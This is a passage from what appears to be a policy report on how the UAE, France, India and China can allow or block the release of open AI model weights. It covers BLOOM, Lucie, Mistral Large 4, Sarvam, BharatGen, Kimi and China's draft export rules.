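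The new rule makes it harder for the United States to put pressure on the UAE. When each shipment needed a licence, American officials could regularly raise objections, including to a planned release of weights. Now they would have to change the rule or threaten to. That would also hurt American companies, because Amazon, Apple and xAI use the same exemption for their operations in the UAE. But the exemption depends on good relations between the two governments, and a later administration could withdraw it.

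Abu Dhabi could still publish a finished model against Washington's wishes, though this would put its next order of chips at risk. The United States can therefore influence the decision, but Abu Dhabi makes it. American influence is probably strongest before training starts, when the UAE still needs the chips.

There is no public sign that the US government has tried to stop an Emirati release. It has had little reason to, since much larger Chinese models can already be downloaded. It would have more reason if the UAE used American chips to build a model that matched the best closed American ones and then planned to release its weights.

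### Why Abu Dhabi gives its models away

Officials mostly describe openness as good for research and fair to poorer users. When TII published Falcon 40B, Al Bannai said it would help researchers and entrepreneurs find new uses, and TII offered computing power for the best proposals. Hacid told Rest of World that access to AI "must be a right for everyone". Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, told Reuters that K2 Horizon was meant to show policymakers that an open model can also be competitive (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

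Journalists have paid more attention to what the UAE gains. Rest of World describes the policy as turning oil profits into digital influence, and suggests that the country could become a go-between for the United States and China. Warner's *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source* links TII's work to the UAE's efforts to rely less on oil exports. Rest of World's article is not very critical. TII reposted it on its website, and the outside experts who praised Falcon worked for software companies, one as a regional manager for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

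Middle East AI News saw the UAE as trying to make Falcon a global standard, like Linux among open-source operating systems. Its main evidence was the $300 million Falcon Foundation, which Al Bannai announced at a summit in February 2024. The foundation was meant to support outside developers and to reassure large customers that someone would maintain the models. Serbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo signed memoranda of understanding on Falcon at the same summit.

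The comparison with Linux is imperfect because many companies fund and steer Linux's development, while one government funded the Falcon Foundation and TII was to run it at first. A foreign ministry that adopted Falcon could keep its copy forever, but would depend on Abu Dhabi for a better one.

TII has acted more like an organization seeking influence than one that considers access a right. It first charged royalties, then dropped them when it wanted more developers to use its models, and it still requires users to credit it. Hacid may still be sincere, and a school that gets a free model benefits whatever Abu Dhabi's reasons were.

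Most of these aims don't require a frontier model. A small model that handles Arabic well can win users in schools and ministries across the region, which may be one reason TII stopped competing on size. Prestige depends more on size, and MBZUAI promoted K2 Horizon as the largest fully open release in history.

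## What do France and India require of models built with public money?

Abu Dhabi owns the laboratories that built Falcon and K2, so it can order them to publish or withhold weights. France and India mostly support models that other people build, through grants, computing time and investment, and over those models they have only the powers they obtained in exchange for their support. In France's main call for projects, promising openness improved an applicant's chances. India's call let builders decide whether to be open. Teams in both countries have published weights anyway, mostly for their own reasons.

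### BLOOM and a public supercomputer

GENCI, the public company that operates the French supercomputer Jean Zay, gives free computing time to research teams that agree to publish their results. In 2022 the BigScience collaboration trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes BigScience as the first large open collaboration of its kind, with more than 1,000 researchers from 250 institutions in 60 countries.

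BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, which OpenAI kept closed. BigScience published the weights in July 2022 under a licence it had written. The licence let anyone use, change and sell the model, but forbade certain uses, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone would commit a crime. Users also had to disclose when a machine had written a text and impose the same limits on anyone they passed the model to. Several of these clauses closely match ones TII later applied to Falcon, and they were just as hard to enforce.

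The French state could have refused BigScience computing time, but once it granted the time, it had little say. GENCI requires teams to publish their results, but a team can comply by publishing a scientific paper and keep the weights private. BigScience, many of whose members worked in other countries, decided to publish the weights and chose the restrictions.

### The call for digital commons

In June 2023 the French government invited bids for generative AI "digital commons" through its France 2030 investment programme. Cap Digital, a Paris technology cluster, summarises the terms in *Appel à projets "Communs numériques pour l’intelligence artificielle générative"*. A resource counts as a digital common if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others, and if nobody reserves it for a restricted group. Teams could propose training data, large models, adaptations of existing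 models, programming interfaces or evaluation tools.

Published weights fit that definition well, but the call required less openness than its title suggests. Reviewers were to pay particular attention to how far a project would make its models and data freely available. This favoured open projects but set no minimum, and Cap Digital's notice names no licence. A programming interface was also an acceptable project, so a team could have proposed a service open to everyone without releasing the underlying weights.

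The definition arguably made openness a condition, because a model reserved for paying customers is not a common. An applicant planning such a model would probably have lost. But the definition does not settle whether the builder may restrict commercial use, or whether free access has to include the weights, on which the call expressed only a preference.

The French government wanted free components to give developers a competitive advantage in bringing products to market. Publishing weights is less selective than giving a grant to a French company, because foreign developers can download them as easily as French ones.

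The terms of payment also limited what the state could ask for. Projects could cost €1 million to €20 million and last one to two years. The state paid 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of industrial research, and 25 to 45 per cent for development closer to a finished product. On a €20 million project that was all research, the state would have paid at most €14 million and the builders at least €6 million. A company that has to earn back that much has reason to resist a strict duty to give the result away.

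Some of the money funded work that involved no decision about weights. One winner, the ArGiMi consortium, includes France's national library, its national broadcasting archive and the AI company Mistral. *Guide juridique sur l'utilisation des données patrimoniales*, by lawyers for the library and the archive (Codant, Musitelli and colleagues, 2026), explains how the law applies to training generative AI on heritage collections. Other developers can use the guide whether or not Mistral releases its models' weights.

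The government followed the commons call with two others. In April 2024 it opened a call, run by the state investment bank Bpifrance, to speed up the use of generative AI in the economy. A government statement on info.gouv.fr presents it as a continuation of the commons call, which the specification, *AAP Accélération des usages de l’IA générative* (2024), describes as an effort to develop shared components for the whole economy. The third call, for "pioneers" of AI, followed in 2025. Its specification, *CDC des Pionniers de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), justifies the spending by technological and economic sovereignty and the need for funding to keep up with the pace of AI. The government had dropped the word "commons" from the titles within a year. This is weak evidence about licence terms, but it suggests that the government had become more interested in French companies using and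 leading in AI than in shared components.

### Lucie and its chatbot

OpenLLM-France, a community founded by the software company LINAGORA, was among the winners of the commons call. Its best-known model, Lucie-7B, has seven billion parameters. Most large models are trained mainly on English text, so the team trained Lucie on equal amounts of French and English, each about a third of the total. Like BLOOM, Lucie was trained on Jean Zay.

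Lucie is more open than almost any model discussed so far. Gouvert and colleagues published the weights, copies saved at intervals during training, the code and nearly all the data, and they call Lucie one of the first language models to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. They left out a collection of texts from Persée, an online archive of French scholarship, because they found copyrighted material in it after training had begun. The collection made up 0.37 per cent of the training text, and they published a list of the documents' addresses instead.

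The French state seems to have rewarded this openness with its grant, but probably did not cause it. LINAGORA had built its business on open-source software, and the team committed from the start to sharing what it could. It had already published the Claire dialogue models, built on Falcon and on a Mistral model. In their paper, Gouvert and colleagues thank Bpifrance for its support but describe the grant as recently begun, with better-behaved versions of Lucie still to come.

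The team had not set out to make a general assistant like ChatGPT, and it released two versions of the model, trained to follow instructions, only as demonstrations. LINAGORA nevertheless opened a public chatbot in January 2025. Users shared its worst answers, including a claim that cows produce edible eggs, and the company closed the site within days. It said it should have explained the model's limits better.

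The weights stayed public after the website closed. The paper, published two months later in March, directs readers to Hugging Face for the base model and the demonstration versions. Closing the website ended the embarrassment, which was the only real problem, since the model's mistakes about cows were not dangerous.

### What France can decide about Mistral

Mistral is a private company in Paris and France's only developer of very large models. The French state is one of its shareholders. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, invested in Mistral's first funding round, which raised about €100 million in 2023, and in its second. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* criticizes the bank because it would not disclose how much it invested in either round. The article says this is more worrying because Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped finance the company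 and was reportedly a shareholder.

Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* lists Bpifrance among the existing investors who joined a September 2025 round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. According to aivancity's *Mistral entre dans la cour des géants*, that round made ASML the largest single shareholder, with about 11 per cent, so the state's share through Bpifrance was smaller. The same article names Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, among the new shareholders.

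In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, which valued the company at more than €21 billion, according to W.Media's *Mistral AI raises €3 billion in record European tech funding round* (2026). Verdict reports that Bpifrance took part again and that the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also invested. At that valuation, half the shares would cost a government more than €10 billion, even if the other owners agreed to sell.

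France therefore cannot outvote Mistral's other shareholders on a release. A small shareholder can sometimes negotiate a veto over some decisions, but neither Bpifrance nor Mistral has announced one over publishing weights. French law lets the government block a foreign takeover of an AI company or attach conditions to it. This power could matter a lot if a foreign buyer planned to stop publishing Mistral's models, but it gives ministers no say over what the present owners publish.

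The French state is also a customer of Mistral, which has agreements with the army and the national employment agency. Whether or not Mistral publishes its general models, the army can buy a private copy of a model to run on its own machines and forbid Mistral to publish a version trained on military data. Ministers who disliked a planned release could threaten to take public contracts elsewhere. The threat would not be very convincing, because the government has promoted Mistral as the French alternative to American and Chinese suppliers and has no other French company of similar size to turn to.

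Foreign governments depend on Mistral's choices but have even less influence over them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six government-backed projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. It lists no new ones after February 2025, which may be one reason Mistral wanted a stronger open model.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4, the company's largest release so far, shows how these limits work in practice. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months, on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a preview through its own service but held the weights back for about three weeks so that developers,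 cybersecurity specialists and government authorities could test the model first.

This was a staged deployment of the kind Casper and colleagues discuss, and it gave officials a chance to object. Franzen does not identify the authorities. If French agencies were among them, they could have asked Mistral to wait, but nothing public suggests that they had the power to require it.

Mistral also kept training the model during the preview. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the extra three weeks improved its results in coding and cyber defence. By Mistral's own figures, the weights it published on 29 October scored 41 per cent on a test of working at a computer's command line, up from 28 per cent in the preview. An agency that tested only the first preview would have judged a weaker model than the one Mistral released.

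According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral said it had seen since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, so it knew of this risk when it published the model. The company said it would tighten the safeguards over the coming months, but copies that people had already downloaded would not change.

Mistral argues for publishing the weights because defenders need such a model. Closed services sometimes refuse requests from security teams because a request to find a weakness looks the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. With the weights, a team can scan its own code without depending on a provider's changing rules. Large 4 also gave attackers less new capability than its size suggests. It scored 51 per cent on a test of finding, reproducing and repairing software vulnerabilities, against 57 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an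 open Chinese model, according to a chart in Mistral's announcement. On a broad index of capabilities, KIberblick reports 26 points for Large 4, 32 for the DeepSeek model and 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

The French government may have accepted this argument, or Mistral may never have asked for its opinion.

Mistral licensed Large 4 more restrictively than Large 3, the 675-billion-parameter model it had released under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 (Mistral, 2025). It wrote a new licence for Large 4, which its documentation calls the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight licence. According to KIberblick, anyone may use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, including commercially. But a company that sells access to hosted models, or belongs to a group that does, needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use.

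| Planned use of Large 4 | Separate licence from Mistral? |
|---|---|
| A company runs it for its own staff | No |
| A company sells software with a fixed feature that relies on it | No |
| A host sells customers access to the model | Yes |

The licence's exception depends on whether customers have "meaningful control" over what goes into the model, but the licence does not define how much control that is. The boundary is therefore unclear for products that let customers write almost any request. The exception resembles TII's hosting rule for Falcon 180B. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is milder in one way because it requires a separate agreement only from groups with revenue above $20 million.

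For a public body, this exception can matter more than the permission to download. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's most powerful processors. The French army can afford them, but a town hall would have to rent access, and a French cloud company would need Mistral's agreement to sell it. The government has invested in Mistral partly so that French institutions have an independent supplier. A licence that let any European cloud company sell access would serve that aim better, but would reduce Mistral's revenue.

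A shareholder with a say in the decision might have argued for Apache 2.0 and lost, or might have welcomed a licence that protected its investment. Bpifrance has reasons to favour either licence, because it manages public money and is also supposed to strengthen French industry.

### What India asks of builders

India started later and put more of its money into a few teams. The IndiaAI Mission, a central government programme with a budget of about 100 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), invited proposals for Indian models on 30 January 2025. The models had to be trained on Indian data and serve Indian needs. IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* records 506 proposals across three rounds.

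Janmabhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, printed the terms of the call. The builder keeps the intellectual property, and the government receives a perpetual licence to use the model "for public use". A panel judges applications on the team's record, technical approach, data, timetable, likely uses, ethics and cost. The printed terms neither require teams to publish their weights nor give them credit for doing so. Teams without a company must form one within 30 days of selection.

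In Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*, Abhishek Singh, a senior official at India's IT ministry, said that the selected model "will be monetised" and that the government would keep full autonomy to use it for the public good. He said teams could start from an existing open-source model if they convinced the experts. Singh did not rule out publishing the model, but he described its builder as a business that would sell it.

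The government's licence would let ministries keep using the model if its builder went bankrupt or raised its prices. It is less clear whether they could also publish the weights. The builder would argue that a right to use a model is not a right to give it away to the builder's competitors, and this seems the more natural reading. A minister might argue, however, that putting the weights online is a public use.

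India has no equivalent of France's Jean Zay supercomputer for these projects, so it pays private suppliers that agreed to offer their processors at a discount. NeGD (2025), the government's digital services division, announced that the mission would cover up to 40 per cent of the cost for eligible users. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* later reported that the selected builders would pay nothing. A team that pays nothing may have to stop when the subsidy ends, while one already paying 60 per cent of its computing bill could continue at a higher cost.

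The mission releases the money in stages. IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India’s foundation AI models* describes grants or computing credits tied to milestones, followed by investment in return for shares. Officials can stop paying at each milestone, but they would have weak grounds for doing so if a team had met its technical targets and refused to publish, unless its contract made publication a milestone. Some contracts may include such a clause, but each selected team signs its own agreement and the government has not made these public.

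Shares could give the state more lasting influence. But the call, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*, leaves the mechanism to "mutual consent and agreement". Builders can refuse the money to stay independent, though those that need it may accept a government director or veto.

The Indian Navy asks for much more. In a notice published by iDEX, the defence ministry's innovation programme, the navy seeks a language model that can run on ships and in secure data centres without an internet connection. The winner trains it on processors paid for by the IndiaAI Mission, as Sarvam and the others do. But the source code, training data and weights "shall remain the exclusive intellectual property of the Indian Navy", so the company that builds the model cannot publish them. The IndiaAI Mission could have required publication just as firmly.

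### What India promised and what builders published

Officials promised more openness than the call required. On 26 April 2025 the mission chose its first builder, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, to develop an open-source 120-billion-parameter model for government and public services, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*. Inc42 reports that Soket AI Labs, one of three companies chosen later, would also build an open-source 120-billion-parameter model. Its descriptions of the other two models, a 14-billion-parameter voice model from Gnani.AI and a 70-billion-parameter multilingual model from Gan.ai, do not mention openness.

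Sarvam had published smaller models before its large one was ready. Sarvam-1 has 2 billion parameters, and Sarvam-M has 24 billion. The company built Sarvam-M on Mistral Small, so a French company's decision to publish weights helped the team India had chosen to reduce the country's dependence on foreign models.

Sarvam presented the large model at the international AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 and kept its promise on openness by publishing the weights in March under Apache 2.0. The model has 105 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, a small difference that hardly matters. *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment of the programme by the Delhi research institute IMPRI, cites the model's page on Hugging Face.

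Sarvam had good reasons to keep its informal promise of an open model even without a binding clause. It sells services built on its models, it was little known outside India, and it hoped for further support from the officials who had announced an open model. An informal promise can bind a company quite well while it expects more public money, but less so once it has enough private investors to manage without the state, and a frontier model would probably attract them.

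A consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a public university, runs BharatGen. IMPRI puts the project's support at between 9 and 9.9 billion rupees, the most of any builder and almost a tenth of the mission's budget. The team eventually plans to build a model with a trillion parameters, but those it has published are far smaller. Param-1, from May 2025, has 2.9 billion parameters, and Param2, presented at the Delhi summit, has 17 billion and covers 22 Indian languages.

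*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists BharatGen among the models that countries have trained from scratch and released with open weights. But the licence for BharatGen's Param-1 forbids commercial use, while Sarvam lets anyone build a business on its model. This is surprising, because BharatGen comes from a public university and Sarvam is a start-up that has to make money. BharatGen may have wanted to keep commercial users for itself, or it may have been cautious with a first model. As a result, an Indian company has fewer rights over Param-1, which Indian taxpayers paid for, than a foreign company has over Sarvam's model.

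### Who could have refused each release

In all five cases the builder made the final choice. The governments' chances to refuse came at different times, and mostly early.

| Model | Public support | Who chose to publish | The state's best chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Time on Jean Zay | BigScience | Before granting computing time |
| Lucie-7B (January 2025) | Time on Jean Zay, France 2030 grant | OpenLLM-France | Before granting computing time |
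| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Minority shareholding, contracts | Mistral | No known power, only persuasion |
| Sarvam-105B (March 2026) | Subsidised processors | Sarvam | At selection or before a milestone payment |
| BharatGen's Param models (2025–26) | Largest Indian subsidy | Consortium led by IIT Bombay | Until the day of publication |

The French state's chance to stop BLOOM and Lucie came before training, when it could judge each team's plans but could not test a model. Refusing the France 2030 grant would not have stopped Lucie, because the grant began when most of the work was done. Refusing time on Jean Zay might have, although LINAGORA could have looked for other computers. In both cases officials knew the team intended to publish the model, so by granting the time they accepted its release without knowing what it would be able to do. The risk was small with models of that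 ability, but it would be larger if a team asked for enough computing power to train a frontier model.

Indian officials could later have tested an early version of Sarvam's model at a milestone and refused to pay for the next stage until the company agreed to keep the weights private. But by then the government had publicly promised an open model, and a refusal would have meant admitting that it had changed its mind. Sarvam might also have published the early version.

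Of these cases, BharatGen is the most like Abu Dhabi's. Its lead institution is public and depends on the ministries that fund it, so its managers would find it hard to refuse an instruction to withhold a model, regardless of the terms of the grant agreement. The Indian government could therefore stop a dangerous BharatGen model just before release, but it might need a new law to stop the same model from Sarvam.

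France has the weakest influence over release, though its model is the most capable of the five. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 three weeks after previewing it, which was long enough for a minister to call the company's chief executive but too short for Parliament to pass a law. The EU's AI Act gives regulators some powers over companies like Mistral, but those powers belong to Brussels, not to the French state as an investor. The French government would have had more influence if it had asked for a veto in 2023, when Mistral was raising its first €100 million and a public investor's money mattered more to it.

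To decide whether weights are released, a government must be able to require release as well as refuse it. If Mistral had kept Large 4 closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark, neither Bpifrance's shares nor the army's contracts would have obliged it to publish the weights. If Sarvam had done the same, the Indian government could still have used the model under its perpetual licence, but Indian universities and start-ups would have had to pay Sarvam for access or download a foreign model.

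## How does China decide which weights may leave the country?

China's government can use export law to stop a private company from publishing its weights, a power that France lacks over Mistral and India lacks over Sarvam. In October 2026 it proposed adding the largest AI models to the list of technologies that need permission to leave the country, but promised to approve open releases almost automatically. The government can't use export licensing to force a release, because a licence allows a company to publish a model without requiring it to.

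### Who builds the models

Private companies build most of China's leading models. They include the young AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), and the large internet groups Alibaba and ByteDance. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also publishes the InternLM models, and state-owned China Telecom has published the TeleChat models. The government could order either organization to publish or withhold a model, much as Abu Dhabi can with TII, but it doesn't own the companies that make the strongest models.

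Those companies disagree about openness. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold access to its Max series for months before deciding to release the weights. Neither seems to have suffered for it, so Beijing has encouraged open models but not required them.

### Why Beijing has favoured open release

The reason for open release that Cheung and Wang stress most is China's shortage of computing power. They report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had five per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. In 2025 America's four biggest technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese rivals together invested less than $40 billion. If Chinese companies publish their weights, developers around the world improve the models at their own expense.

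Publishing weights also frees up chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Foreign users who run a published model on their own machines reduce that load.

Liang's two-year gap is much longer than the three-month gap Raschka measured between the best open and closed models. This may be because Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip, or because American ones are holding back better models. Liang was also talking to investors, so he had a reason to stress how much more computing power DeepSeek needed.

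Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips because developers have spent years writing for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A chipmaker with a model's weights can tune its own software to that model, and it needs nobody's permission if the weights are public. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced that two of its systems could run it, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Liang expects Chinese chips to wear down Nvidia's advantage quickly, although it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

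The government's own use of AI is another reason to favor open weights. Cheung and Wang cite an argument by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei that a Chinese closed model would keep data in the country and allow oversight, but its supplier could still cut off service. A ministry or bank with its own copy of the weights avoids that risk and can also train the copy on classified data.

Only some of these reasons require foreigners to have the weights. Huawei and the ministries would do just as well if Chinese companies shared their weights only inside China, provided that nobody leaked them. Beijing needs foreign users for the free improvements and for influence abroad. If it decided the danger outweighed those benefits, it could try to keep the strongest models at home without giving up the other benefits.

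### The meetings of summer 2026

By June 2026, Chinese officials were discussing limits on which model weights could leave the country. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks led by the Ministry of Commerce and involving the state planning agency. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

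According to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026), Chinese officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, including some not yet released. They also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Reuters reported the meetings on 7 July.

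Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the consultations also covered chip companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises the proposals as covering models, training data and chip designs.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters report and published the model's weights on 27 July. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it.

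The day after the launch, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi next spoke about risk and keeping AI controllable, and closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Webster concludes that in August the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

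### What Announcement No. 48 does

The Chinese government first answered this question publicly on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry issued a joint announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It contains a proposal that has no legal force yet and a registration duty that took effect the same day.

The proposal would revise China's catalogue of controlled technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the previous version, explains that the catalogue has two parts, one for prohibited technologies and one for restricted technologies. Nobody may export the prohibited ones, but companies may export the restricted ones if the authorities approve, under procedures set out in other laws.

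The ministries want to add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar panels and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. Anyone could comment until 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the new limits on AI models are still a draft.

The registration duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must register on the ministry's website. This includes exports that had already begun on 16 October but were not finished. Registration is compulsory in four situations:

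- the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad
- the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, becomes a foreign entity
- the ministry expressly tells the company to register

Publishing weights most likely falls under the second, because an open licence gives people abroad permission to use the model. A foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company would fall under the third, even if no file left the country.

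The form is poorly suited to open releases. It covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. A company that puts weights on Hugging Face has no particular recipient, makes them available worldwide and charges nothing. The announcement also doesn't list test results among the things to report, so an official reading the form would learn that a release was coming, but not whether the model could help someone break into a bank.

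The announcement requires companies to inform the government by registering, but it sets no waiting period and states no grounds for refusing a registration. A company that has registered can apparently go ahead. Officials could still call a company to object, and a Chinese company would probably listen.

For now, the registration duty also covers technologies that the ministries plan to prohibit. A company that owns such a technology therefore has a reason to export it before the ban takes effect, unless another law already forbids the export. The ministries may have wanted the registrations partly to see which companies were rushing to export.

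### Which models the draft would restrict

The best explanation of the technical limits comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Its post of 22 October, reprinted as Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, gives three numerical tests for large models. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, presents them as alternatives, so meeting one is enough:

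- training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- the model has more than 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

The first two tests can give different answers for the same model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word, which makes them cheaper to train. A common estimate of training effort is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text.

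Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times what it used for Kimi K2 in 2025. The model is therefore probably below the limit on training compute, though well above the limit on size.

A company could stay below both limits by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it efficiently. Only the ranking test, which is the vaguest, would then cover it. The ministry's spokesperson didn't say who would rank the models or on which tasks. A model's rank also falls as competitors release better ones, so a company might avoid this test by waiting a few months.

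Two further rules depend on the training data, whatever the model's size. The draft would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". China's 2021 Data Security Law defines core data as information bearing on national security, the foundations of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests, with important data a lower category. A small model trained on military logistics records could face a ban that would not apply to a giant model trained on public websites. The rules protect Chinese secrets, which a model can sometimes reproduce, but training data is a poor guide to how useful the model would be to a criminal.

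The draft would also restrict agents above a certain level of performance and prohibit those built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters, in answers published by ifeng.com, that the prohibited list would include AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and that the restricted list would include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

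The scope of these two cyber entries is unclear, because almost any model that programs well can write some malicious code and find some weaknesses. A broad reading would stop China's best open models from leaving the country, while a narrow one would cover only tools built for those tasks. The ministries probably mean the narrow one, since the spokesperson promised that most AI technology would remain free to export. But that reading leaves out the general models that attackers are most likely to download.

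### What counts as an export

The spokesperson said that an export happens when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. When a foreigner uses a Chinese model through an API, an app or a website, the weights stay where they are, so the ministry doesn't count these services as exports of the model. It also doesn't count lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

Installing a restricted model abroad counts as an export. A company can get an automatic licence if it installs the model on its own overseas cloud, where the ministry considers the risk fairly controllable, or if it publishes the weights openly. This licence is granted on filing, without case-by-case judgement, and the spokesperson said that companies can, in essence, export as soon as they have reported.

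| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not an export |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Not an export |
| Installed on the developer's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence available |
| Private copy on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence, unless an exception applies |
| New weights published for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
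| Weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

The private copy gets the strictest treatment in this table, which is odd if the concern is misuse. If Zhipu wanted to install a restricted model for one bank in Malaysia, officials could examine the deal, and China's technology trade regulations give them 30 working days to decide on an ordinary application. But Zhipu could publish the same weights just by making a filing, and anyone could then download them, including criminal groups. A company that failed to get a licence for the private sale could therefore publish the model instead.

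The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy, because a private sale might give valuable technology to a single foreign competitor, while an open release brings China the outside improvements and goodwill it wants. The automatic licence also covers Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards.

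The automatic licence probably doesn't apply to prohibited technologies. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that prohibited technologies may not leave China, while companies can apply for permission to export restricted ones. A model trained on core data would then have to stay in China even if its developer wanted to publish it.

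Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with technology for training and shared projects. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's technical limits with American rules that sort countries into groups. The promise to members weakens that contrast because it gives them easier access than other countries get.

### One chance to refuse

The announcement does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports this exemption and a promise of automatic licences for future open releases. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, but anyone may keep sharing it because Moonshot published it in July.

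China can therefore control a given set of weights only before the developer first publishes them. The limit is technical as well as legal, since nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people abroad already have.

Officials get another chance to block a release each time a company trains a published model further, because nobody outside the company has the new weights yet. But they can stop only the improvement, since the older model stays available and foreign developers can train it further themselves. If officials granted licences automatically for a year, they would have much less left to protect than they do today.

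The wording also leaves a gap for models trained abroad. If a Chinese company trained a model in its own data centre in Singapore and published it from there, the weights would never have been inside China. The ministry might argue that the training methods had come from China, or that the parent company still needed permission.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro under the rules

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test of these rules so far, because it is well above the size limit and Moonshot published it while the registration duty was in force. Moonshot first offered the model through its own apps and API. Under the ministry's explanation, that wasn't an export, even for users outside China.

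The weights Moonshot published on 4 November were a new export. The July release of Kimi K3 didn't cover them, because the new version had been trained further in coding, financial research and long tasks. The draft was still open for comment, so Moonshot needed no export licence. But at 2.8 trillion parameters the model was on the draft list, and publishing it licensed it for use abroad, so Moonshot should have registered first.

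Whether Moonshot registered is not public. TechNode's report of the release doesn't mention registration. Yuyuan Tantian's post named two companies that had registered, but it appeared almost two weeks before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot may well have registered without announcing it, since the process seems easy and ignoring the Commerce Ministry's new rule would have been a needless risk. The spokesperson also said that exporters must judge for themselves whether the rules cover them, so Moonshot might have decided that they didn't, though the size limit makes that hard to defend.

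If the draft had already been law, Moonshot would have needed a licence, which it would have received automatically unless the model had used core data. The model would have come out on about the same day, and the only difference would have been a document in the ministry's files.

The world's best open-weight model thus left China without any known government decision to allow it. Officials may have discussed the release privately with Moonshot, but no published rule required them to.

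### DeepSeek and MiniMax

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, within a week of the announcement. Stan reports that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment. Yuyuan Tantian's post was written to calm fears that China was closing its models, and it doesn't name the models or give dates. The claim is still believable, because either company could easily have contradicted it.

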